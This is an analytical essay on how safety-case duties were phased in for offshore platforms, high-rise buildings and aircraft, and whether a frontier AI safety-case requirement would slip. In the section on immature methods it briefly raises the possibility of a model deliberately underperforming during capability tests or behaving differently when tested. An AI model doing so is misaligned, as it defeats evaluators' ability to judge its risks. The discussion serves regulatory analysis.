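Business groups have asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the rules should apply no earlier than 12 months after their publication, or that the state should at least offer a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general's office had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind the office later.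 Until 2030, the law itself normally requires the attorney general to give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, though not if they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Some of the open questions affect how companies build their systems. The October draft would make a lender name each data broker and database it used, but the Chamber wants lenders to name only categories of source. A lender can't finish its notices until it knows which version will apply. On the consumer side, the privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the likely users of such software and does not let people sue. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

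### Justified and tactical delay

Some postponements are justified. Notified bodies could not have replaced all the old medical device certificates by May 2024, so keeping that date would have taken devices away from patients, whatever manufacturers' motives for seeking a delay. Late guidance also justifies extra time, because companies can waste money guessing what a rule will require.

Small firms have a further argument, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A €200,000 compliance cost is 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of €1 billion and 10% for one with sales of €2 million. Colorado's new law has no size threshold and covers nonprofits too, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. California's law exempts companies with revenue below about $28 million unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data.

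The best evidence on whether a delay is justified is what companies did before asking for it. If they have filed complete applications and are waiting for an assessor, the shortage of assessors is real. If few have applied, they may be waiting for the legislature to postpone the deadline. For medical devices, the queue was real, but the rush of applications before the 2024 cut-off suggests that many makers could have applied sooner.

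Another useful test of a delay is whether the extra time matches what is missing. The Chamber asked for 12 months from when the final rules are published, so its request responds to a real gap. But the same letter asks the attorney general to narrow several of the duties, so a longer wait would also allow more time to negotiate them. Colorado's postponement in August 2025 looks more tactical, because its main purpose was to give legislators time to rewrite the law.

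Warnings of shortages are easier to check when they include the names of the products, the number of people who use them and the available substitutes. An authority can compare the warnings with sales data and what the same companies tell their investors. A listed company that warns legislators it will have to withdraw a major product should normally warn its shareholders too.

A company's response to conditions can also help show why it wants a delay. A company that really needs time loses little by agreeing to apply now and finish later, while one hoping for repeal would have to spend money it expects to save. The test is imperfect because applying can cost little, as it did for device makers who signed up on time and delivered their documents late.

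Even good evidence that companies delayed on purpose may not help a legislature that collects it in the last few months before a deadline. If most makers of an essential device are unready, patients will suffer from the shortage whether the makers were unlucky or chose to wait. The same evidence is much more useful a year or two earlier, when companies still have time to prepare and the legislature can refuse an extension without causing a shortage.

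## Safety cases and how the laws that already require them were phased in

The impact assessments that Colorado abandoned would have made employers describe the risks of their software. In a safety case, a company must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and outsiders can challenge that argument. Britain first formally required safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). It has since extended the requirement to offshore platforms and high-rise buildings.

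### A safety case for a dough mixer

Suppose a bakery buys a large dough mixer with a steel arm that could break a baker's wrist. Opening the lid of the bowl cuts the motor and applies a brake. A very small safety case for the mixer might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Trained staff can mix dough in this bakery without the moving arm hitting them |
| Argument | The lid keeps hands out while the arm turns, and if someone opens it, the arm stops before a hand can reach it |
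| Evidence | 200 timed stops, the slowest taking 0.30 seconds; a measured distance of 60 cm from lid to arm; a test in which cutting the switch's cable stopped the motor |
| Assumptions | A hand moves at no more than 1.6 metres a second; nobody disables the switch |
| Conditions for review | A monthly test finds a stop longer than 0.35 seconds; someone changes the brake, bowl or lid; the mixer injures anyone |

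The argument depends on a short calculation of how long a hand takes to reach the arm:

0.6 m ÷ 1.6 m per second = 0.375 seconds

The arm stops in 0.30 seconds, 0.075 seconds before the hand can reach it. If the brake wears until a stop takes 0.40 seconds, the hand arrives first and the claim is false, although the mixer looks the same. The monthly test is meant to detect the wear before this happens.

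An assessor would look for the weakest part of the case, which is probably the assumption that nobody disables the switch. Bakers often add flour during mixing, and a lid that stops the machine slows them down, so eventually someone will tape the switch shut. The maker would have to respond, perhaps by adding a chute for flour, and then revise the case.

Real safety cases contain many such claims in layers, and engineers often diagram them, with each claim branching into smaller ones until it reaches evidence. Feakins and colleagues stress that a company should start the case when development begins and update it until it retires the system. A safety case therefore creates both a pre-market duty and a runtime duty.

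### Why a regulator has to judge the argument

An inspector with a checklist would check that the mixer has a lid and that the lid has a switch, so a mixer with a worn brake would pass. Certification against a standard is better, since the standard could include a stopping time, and two laboratories should get the same measurement. But the committee that wrote the standard decided in advance which hazards matter for mixers in general. With a safety case, the maker has to find the hazards of this mixer in this bakery, including any that the committee missed.

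This makes safety cases attractive for new technology, because a duty to submit one can start before anyone has written a standard. Late standards helped to delay the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The drawback is more work for the assessor, who has to decide whether 0.075 seconds is enough and whether 200 stops are a fair test, and two competent assessors may disagree.

The regulator can't easily avoid deciding whether to accept a safety case. Barrell, who ran Britain's offshore safety regulator, defended formal acceptance in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) because he thought it inconsistent for the authorities to demand a demonstration of safety and then neither accept nor reject it. According to his successor's paper, *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* (Allison, 1995), inspectors had to move from "almost a tick-list approach" to difficult professional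 judgements about a complex and fast-changing industry. Allison called this shift "something of a sea change".

### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in November 1990 that every offshore installation have a safety case that the regulator had accepted. The government agreed to all 106 of his recommendations. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force on 31 May 1993.

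Operators of platforms and drilling rigs already at work had to submit a safety case by 30 November 1993. The certification duty took effect at the end of November 1995, when it became illegal to operate without an accepted case. In between, a platform could keep producing as long as its case was with the regulator.

Neither date slipped. Hansard's *Offshore Safety* (1993), from the official record of Parliament, reports that 214 of 215 safety cases arrived by the first deadline and that the last was delayed in transit from Norway. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, counted 216 cases, all on time, in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). A minister told Parliament that, by June 1995, no operator had asked for an exemption from the submission deadline (Hansard (1995)).

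The government paid for assessors before the safety cases arrived. It moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in April 1991 and promised to raise the budget from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95. Barrell started with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors. The target was about 400 by April 1994. Direct spending was £11.5 million in 1991–92 and was forecast to reach £19.9 million the following year (Hansard, 1992).

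Even so, HSE came close to missing the second deadline. It had planned to finish assessing 118 cases by the end of March 1995 but had finished 92, of which it had accepted 89. Two months later it had accepted 102 cases of all kinds. At that pace of six or seven a month, it would have accepted about 140 by the end of November. It accepted 225 for existing installations, according to Baily (1996) of HSE in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, so it must have more than tripled its pace in the last six months.

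Some of the acceleration came from better organisation. In *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (Hudson, 1994), another HSE official describes how the regulator and the industry picked 64 cases as "exemplars" for early assessment. Operators then corrected the same faults in their remaining cases before HSE examined those in detail. HSE also found that it had been assessing too much and duplicating work. It began raising problems by telephone before sending formal notes. By mid-1994 many unfinished cases needed only an answer on one or two technical topics.

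HSE also accepted many safety cases on the basis of a programme of future work because, Baily explains, operators did not have time to make all the necessary improvements before November 1995. It refused no cases, though one rig's owner withdrew its case after HSE objected and stopped offering the rig in British waters. The acceptance deadline would have been much harder to meet if operators had needed to finish the work first.

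The assessments led to changes on platforms. HSE required 22 major engineering changes and 694 smaller ones, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (1995). In a sample of thirteen installations, HSE calculated that planned improvements would cut expected deaths from 4 a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70%. Most of the fall came from three old platforms, and the figures came from the operators' own safety cases. Other rules and the industry's own efforts also contributed. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what the regulations achieved, though it is a reasonable sign of what operators had agreed to do.

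Complying with the regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. At its promised peak, the regulator's budget would have totalled £175 million over five years, at most about a seventh of the industry's cost. Operators now pay for the time the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) spends assessing their safety cases, as set out in its *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024).

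### High-rise buildings in England

A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, and Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. In England, the Act's stricter regime covers residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The Act created the Building Safety Regulator and two systems, one for building work and one for occupied towers.

A developer has to pass three "gateways". At gateway 1, the planning authority considers fire safety before granting permission. Construction can't begin until the regulator approves the design at gateway 2, and nobody may move in until it approves the finished building at gateway 3. *Latest building control approval application data* (2026), from the construction cost data provider BCIS, says gateway 2 covers compliance with the Building Regulations, the management of the project and the competence of the team. This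 review is narrower than a full safety case, but the assessors still have to judge a design on its merits.

The system started in October 2023, and the law gave the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building. Some applicants waited more than 40, according to CIOB's *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings* (2025). The table combines figures in Housing Today (2026) with the regulator's own, from its mid-2026 release (Building Safety Regulator (2026)) and from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026):

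| Period | Median time to approve a new building | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43 weeks | 39% |
| April to June 2026 | 22 weeks | 89% |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 weeks | 95% |

The long waits were due in large part to scarce expertise. At the start of October 2025, 91 older applications for new buildings were still open. Of these, 27 were waiting for a building inspector, 8 for a fire engineer and only 11 for the applicant, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025). The regulator had by then given new applications to a separate "innovation unit", and by late February 2026 only three of the 91 were left (Building Safety Regulator, 2026).

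But new applications kept the queue from shrinking. The regulator had 152 live new-build cases in October 2025, 155 in February 2026 and 183 in November, after developers rushed to apply before a new levy began on 1 October.

Refurbishments make up most of the backlog. The regulator had 952 in progress in mid-2026 and 1,116 on 1 November. In the twelve weeks before that date it received 470 applications and decided 218. The backlog grew by less than the difference, because the regulator returns many applications as invalid and applicants withdraw others. Across all types of work, 1,687 gateway 2 applications were live on 1 November. No new building that had passed gateway 2 had yet reached final assessment at gateway 3.

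The government did not suspend gateway 2 when the queue formed, so the duty did not slip and the delay fell on developers. Makers of older medical devices can keep selling under the old rules while they wait, but developers could not keep building that way. The delay held up new homes, and the families who might have lived in them are hard to identify. It is more troubling for the 292 live applications to repair existing towers, typically by replacing dangerous cladding, because residents live with the danger while the regulator considers the repair, for a median of 32 weeks.

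For occupied towers, the regulator avoided such a queue by deciding when owners must apply. Owners have had to prepare a safety case since January 2024, when the duties became enforceable. Under the official guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, they must send in the report only when the regulator asks for it or tells them to apply for a certificate. Once told to apply, they have 28 days to do so. The regulator started with the tallest buildings and those with known structural or cladding risks. *Building Assessment Certificates* (Woodhall, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the regulator had told 1,440 owners to apply and "only a tiny number" had not done so.

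A fire specialist, a structural assessor and a lead official examine each report, mostly without visiting the building, and usually need at least six months, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Assessment Certificates for higher-risk buildings*. If each assessment took six months and a team could handle five buildings at once, clearing 1,440 within a year would take 144 teams, or 432 people. But residents don't have to move out during the assessment, and a refusal does not automatically mean a building is unsafe. Slow assessment therefore puts little pressure on ministers to change the date.

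### Automated driving

Laws on automated cars are at an earlier stage. UNECE, the UN body that wrote the rules on car cybersecurity, has drafted a regulation that would require the maker of an automated driving system to write a safety case. An approval authority would audit the case and the company's safety management before the cars go on sale. The maker would then have to monitor the cars and report safety problems, so the pre-market and runtime duties would start together, as they did for car cybersecurity.

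A working group agreed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to governments for a vote in June. The cybersecurity regulation took about seven months to enter into force after adoption. If the new regulation takes as long, a carmaker could not get approval under it before about the start of 2027, and each country would still have to decide whether to make it compulsory.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to authorise a vehicle before anyone can use it as self-driving, and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. The Law Commissions, the official law reform advisers whose work led to the Act, had recommended that companies submit a safety case when they apply for authorisation. The Act leaves such details to later regulations.

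When the Act passed, ministers talked of having self-driving vehicles on British roads by 2026. In June 2025 they set a new target of the second half of 2027 for the full system, and brought forward a permit scheme for pilot driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. The target for the full system moved by about a year, but Parliament had let ministers choose the start date, so there is no enacted date to measure a delay against. It is too early to tell from either regime whether a safety-case duty for cars will start on time.

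### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped around the time of mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The design had contained this weakness for decades, but the Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case for the aircraft before the crash.

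Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, published the official review in October 2009. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's project team had produced the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with another defence company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its part, roughly 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and 30% "unclassified".

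Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what their writers already believe. Offshore cases had some of the same faults. Hudson found that consultants and staff had often written separate sections that did not connect. One accepted case relied on the platform's original drawings to show that an explosion could vent safely, although the operator had since installed new equipment. More than one in five offshore workers in HSE's survey thought HSE wrote the safety cases.

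Some critics object to the method itself. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it could fail instead. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on the danger. The Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

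Defenders reply that the Nimrod illustrates the problem with writing a safety case for an old system after the important decisions have been made. Feakins and colleagues argue that a proper case grows out of the search for hazards during development and leads to changes in the design. That doesn't fully answer Leveson, since designers can also be overconfident from the beginning. It also offers little help with legacy products, whose design is already finished. Even for new platforms, HSE complained that some operators submitted their design cases too late for its comments to make much difference.

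In its defence, HSE argued that companies work harder when they know an expert will probe the result. One manager told its researchers, "The Safety Case Regulations forced us to go back to first principles". In a limited sample, only about 10% of HSE's formal queries led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest produced clarifications or more information. HSE suspected that the indirect effect was at least as large, but could not measure it. The industry association pointed to a 44% fall in injury rates between 1988–89 and 1993–94, but that period ended before HSE had accepted most of the cases, so the fall is poor evidence that the cases reduced injuries.

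A better reply is that the Ministry of Defence owned and flew the Nimrod and also accepted its safety case, whereas HSE had no stake in oil production. But HSE, though independent, accepted the case with the outdated drawings, and the error came to light in follow-up work afterwards.

### Conditions that helped the offshore dates hold

The offshore regulator, HSE, had a small number of cases and knew how many to expect. In April 1992 it already had one inspector for every two cases it would receive. The Building Safety Regulator gets more refurbishment applications in six weeks than HSE received for all existing platforms and rigs. The offshore operators were also few enough to deal with collectively, and senior managers from HSE and the industry associations met every two months to settle problems that affected many cases.

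HSE received funding early and more than doubled its offshore staff in the year before the government made the regulations. The high-rise regulator, by contrast, was still short of inspectors and fire engineers two years after gateway 2 opened. Hiring takes time even with a generous budget, and assessors who can judge an argument are harder to find than people who can follow a test procedure.

The separate deadlines for submission and acceptance were just as useful. HSE had every safety case two years before it had to finish assessing them, so it could choose the order, start with the exemplars and see how far behind it was. Operators could not put off writing their cases in the hope that HSE would be late. At gateway 2, by contrast, developers apply whenever they like and can't build until they have an answer, so a surge of applications immediately creates a queue.

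Splitting the deadlines is not enough by itself. The EU did the same for older medical devices in 2023, and notified bodies may still not clear their queue in time. The offshore regime also had advantages that a legislature can't easily copy, because Piper Alpha had made further delay politically difficult and the oil companies could afford to spend more than £1 billion.

Accepting promises was a concession, and HSE had to follow up on them after the deadline. It drew up a rolling three-year inspection plan for each installation, based partly on the accepted safety case. Inspectors then went offshore to check whether the operator had made the promised improvements.

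## Would a safety-case duty for frontier AI slip?

Offshore operators had 30 months to get their safety cases accepted, and their platforms stayed in place throughout. A company that releases five AI models a year would release about a dozen in that time. A regulator working at the pace of the older safety-case regimes would often examine models that their developers had already replaced.

A duty to file a safety case before release would probably start on time, because the EU and California already require similar documents and those requirements took effect on schedule. A duty to wait for a regulator to accept the case would probably slip, because experts have not settled how to judge one and the strongest American proposal allows 18 months to set up the whole system.

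### Duties already in force

| Law | Duty | Type | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and risk assessment for general-purpose models | Filing | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Reporting serious incidents | Runtime | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework and a report on each new model | Filing | 1 January 2026 |
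| California, SB 53 | Reporting critical safety incidents | Runtime | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework | Filing | 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Reporting safety incidents | Runtime | 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws makes a developer wait for outside approval before it releases a model.

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the high-risk systems whose rules the legislature postponed. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (The Framework Newsletter, 2026). Providers must document how they built and tested a model. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission could not fine providers until August 2026.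 The legislature planned this delay from the start, so it isn't a slip, but the duties had little force in the meantime.

Most large developers use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company outside the code must show compliance another way. A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin the developer has left, and what would make that explanation no longer true. Those are the main parts of a safety case. But the developer can release the model without waiting for a reply, and it may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim version.

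The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties began. Dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause that month. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. One likely reason for the difference is that a few developers could follow a document that experts had written in less than a year, whereas thousands of providers of high-risk systems were waiting for standards that had been in development for more than two years.

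California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. Many questions are still open, including how detailed a framework has to be.

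New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have taken effect 90 days later, but she had already agreed with legislators to amend it. Strictly counted, the Act's duties have slipped by about nine months, but they all moved together, so New York offers no evidence that one type of duty slips more than another. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

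### American proposals of late 2026

Certification duties for frontier models exist only in bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would do the checking, so the government would have to find and vet them first, as EU member states must with notified bodies.

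Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, the government would place its own evaluators inside AI companies, test models against its own safety standards and block those it found unacceptably dangerous.

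Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model in use almost as soon as the Act became law. Most of the Act, including evaluations before release, would by design start 18 months later. The emergency power needs little preparation, whereas the evaluations need staff, standards and access to the companies.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on verification organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards. It would therefore be the easiest of the three to start on time.

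Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. If the SAFE AI Act then became law on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would take effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next presidential inauguration. A new president could not change a statutory date without Congress, but could appoint people who would be slow to write the standards.

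Other proposals put more of the burden on the government. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a release only if a model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Under a safety case, the developer would instead have to show that the model is safe enough. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A Senate draft from September would have created a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

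The White House has meanwhile relied on voluntary agreements. An executive order set up voluntary evaluations and early government access to frontier models (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). At the end of September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A federal task force told developers to report incidents in October (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Incident reporting came before outside checks here too, although neither is a legal duty that could slip.

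### Safety cases that companies already promise

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case review before the external launch of any model that has reached a "critical capability level", at which it could do severe harm without safeguards. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. For the last of these, the company also promised a review before large-scale internal use.

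Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would make a case about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and moved to periodic risk reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for internal reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but doesn't label them safety cases.

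These promises make a legal duty easier to start, because the companies already have staff who collect the evidence and write it up. But the promises cover only a few catastrophic risks. A law that also covered, say, harm to children's mental health would require arguments that the companies have not prepared under any of these frameworks.

Each company also writes its own case and decides whether to accept it, as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod aircraft. The company can rewrite its promise too. The voluntary cases are therefore a poor guide to how long an outside review would take.

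### Immature methods

A safety-case duty can start without a finished standard, but the regulator still needs some idea of what a good argument looks like.

Suppose that a developer claims its model cannot help an unskilled person break into a hospital's network. This is an inability argument, for which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have built a template. The developer sets up 100 realistic break-ins, and the model fails every one. It can then be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3%:

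1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

But a real attacker can also try 100 times. If the success rate were 3%, the chance that at least one attempt worked would be

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95

So a model could produce these test results and still almost certainly succeed for a patient attacker. The developer could run thousands of tests, but it would still have to argue that they resemble real hospitals, that its staff tried hard enough to make the model succeed, and that the model was not performing below its ability during the tests. The maker of a dough mixer does not have to rule out that the machine behaves differently because it is being tested.

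The inability argument also fails once a model passes the tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will stop misuse, which is harder to test because attackers may invent new tricks.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from conventional safety engineering, think that most work on frontier safety cases uses the name but little of the method. In that work, the argument for release is typically that tests of the finished model found nothing bad. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that tests before release are only one part of the argument. They also criticise a published example that omits the reasoning linking its evidence to a claim, and a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed rules.

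Their criticism matters for timing because a developer can't supply evidence about its training decisions if it didn't collect any at the time. If a regulator agreed with Feakins and colleagues, a developer would need to start the safety case before it trained the model, perhaps a year before release. If the regulator accepted tests of the finished model, the case would take much less time but show less. If the law didn't specify which approach it required, developers would be unsure when to begin.

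General standards offer limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and address systems with a narrow purpose. A standard usually begins with the intended use, which works for software that sorts CVs but not for a model that people use for almost anything. The paper also describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and finds no stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. Some of its open problems are disputes about evidence, but others exist because companies haven't done what experts already agree on. A legal deadline could fix the second group fairly quickly.

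Some researchers would prefer no safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing a case harms a company's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. This is fair in principle, but a company rushing to meet a new legal deadline is likely to write the case at the end of development.

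Immature methods would therefore be more likely to delay a duty to get a safety case approved than a duty to file one. The EU's model reports show that a developer can file an argument before experts agree on its form. But if an agency has to accept or reject the argument, a company it turns down could sue, and the agency might find it hard to defend its refusal without published criteria. American agencies often miss deadlines for writing rules, so criteria due within 18 months could easily be late.

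### Who could judge a safety case

Few people outside the frontier developers have evaluated their strongest models. The Carnegie Endowment report concludes that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Developers and the state are also competing for staff. Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the state office that receives California's incident reports. Six companies seeking outside auditors by the end of December will recruit from the same small group.

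Qualified assessors may also disagree about the same safety case. One trained in aviation safety might reject a case built only on tests of the finished model, while one from AI research might accept it.

A regulator could reduce the effect of such disagreements by using several assessors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three assessors each reach the verdict most experts would reach 80% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote would then match that verdict about 90% of the time:

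0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

In practice, assessors share training and assumptions, so the gain would be smaller. A developer whose case was rejected could probably still find a qualified expert who would have accepted it.

### The number of assessors

The work itself would not need many people. Suppose that six developers each release five models a year, and that each safety case takes 24 assessor-weeks, such as three people for eight weeks. An assessor works about 45 weeks a year after holidays and training:

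6 × 5 × 24 = 720 assessor-weeks a year

720 ÷ 45 = 16 full-time assessors

The 16 assessors would work out to roughly one for every two cases, the same ratio as Britain's offshore regulator had in 1992. They would cost $8 million a year, at $500,000 each including overheads. Even if each case took three times as long, the regulator would need only 48 people, compared with the more than 6,000 employed by EU notified bodies.

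Specialisation limits how many cases the 16 assessors can handle at once. If each case needs one expert in biology, one in cybersecurity and one in misalignment, the 16 would include about five of each. Developers often release models at about the same time to keep up with their rivals. If all six submitted in the same week, one would have to wait for an expert to be free, and if one biologist had resigned, two would have to wait. A regulator this small would need spare staff to be reliable.

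### Eight weeks out of ten

Time is a tighter constraint than staff. Five releases a year means one every 10.4 weeks. An eight-week review leaves 2.4 weeks before the next release, so if the assessors ask for a new test that takes a month, the review will overlap with the next one. If the regulator took 43 weeks, the median for England's Building Safety Regulator in August 2025, four newer models would be waiting by the time it approved the first.

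Overlapping reviews would not by themselves reduce the number of models a developer can release. A developer could train its next model while the regulator examined the current one, and still release five a year, each eight weeks later than otherwise. But a model that is the company's newest for only about ten weeks would spend eight of them in review before anyone could buy it. A developer would therefore have a much stronger objection to an eight-week review than a pump maker, whose product may sell for ten years.

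Many releases are updates of an earlier model, and revising a safety case could take less work than writing a new one. The calculation assumes that every release needs a full review, so it overstates the load if a law requires less review for small changes. But developers have found that modest additional training can change what a model can do, so the regulator would have to examine an update closely enough to know that the change is small.

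Instead of postponing the duty, a regulator under this pressure could accept more on trust, as Britain's offshore regulator did in 1995. The duty would then start on time but require less than the legislature intended. For frontier models, this seems at least as likely as a formal postponement, and outsiders would find it harder to notice because much of a safety case would be confidential.

### Models already released

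The EU postponed the certification deadline for older medical devices by up to 55 months because hospitals were already using those devices. Frontier models create less pressure to postpone. A customer can keep using the current model while the next one is under review, and most users move to a newer model within months. The EU gave general-purpose models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. At five releases a year, a developer would have released ten newer models by then, so the extra time mostly covers models that few people still use.

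The same speed makes a delay more costly for the public. With 30 releases a year across the six developers, the number of models released without an accepted safety case grows quickly:

| Delay | Where this length comes from | Models released in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | The AI Act's postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems | 40 |
| 18 months | The SAFE AI Act's planned start | 45 |
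| 43 months | The EU's extension for high-risk medical devices | About 108 |

Developers would probably replace most of those models before the duty began, so only the last few would still need an exemption. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but if the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are public, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it.

A developer of open weights would therefore have a reason to publish before the start date, because a pre-market duty would never apply to that version. Others could then train it further. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider only if, as a rule of thumb, it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most people who adapt a model use far less, so nobody would have to write a safety case for their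 versions, even those with the safeguards removed.

This would weaken the case for keeping the date, though it would not itself cause a delay. Developers of closed models could argue, with some justification, that the rule delays their products while leaving similar ones available.

### Competition instead of shortages

Developers who want the duty delayed can't warn of shortages, because no patient would go without treatment if a new model were eight weeks late. Their strongest argument would be international competition, above all with China. American legislators already accept part of that argument. When Jay Obernolte proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, he said that regulation had to keep pace "without undermining American innovation", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

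A duty that applies to every model on sale in the United States would also bind foreign companies that sell there. It would hold back American companies abroad only if it stopped them releasing a model anywhere before approval at home. Even then, if a review delayed each release by eight weeks while developers kept working, they would stay about eight weeks behind rather than losing another eight weeks with every model.

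That reasoning fails if the duty covers internal use, because developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If a company's own researchers had to wait eight weeks to use each new model, the delays would add up with each generation. After five releases, the company could be as much as 40 weeks behind a foreign rival with no such rule. The actual gap would be smaller, because researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, but the competition argument would be much stronger than for a duty that applies only to sales.

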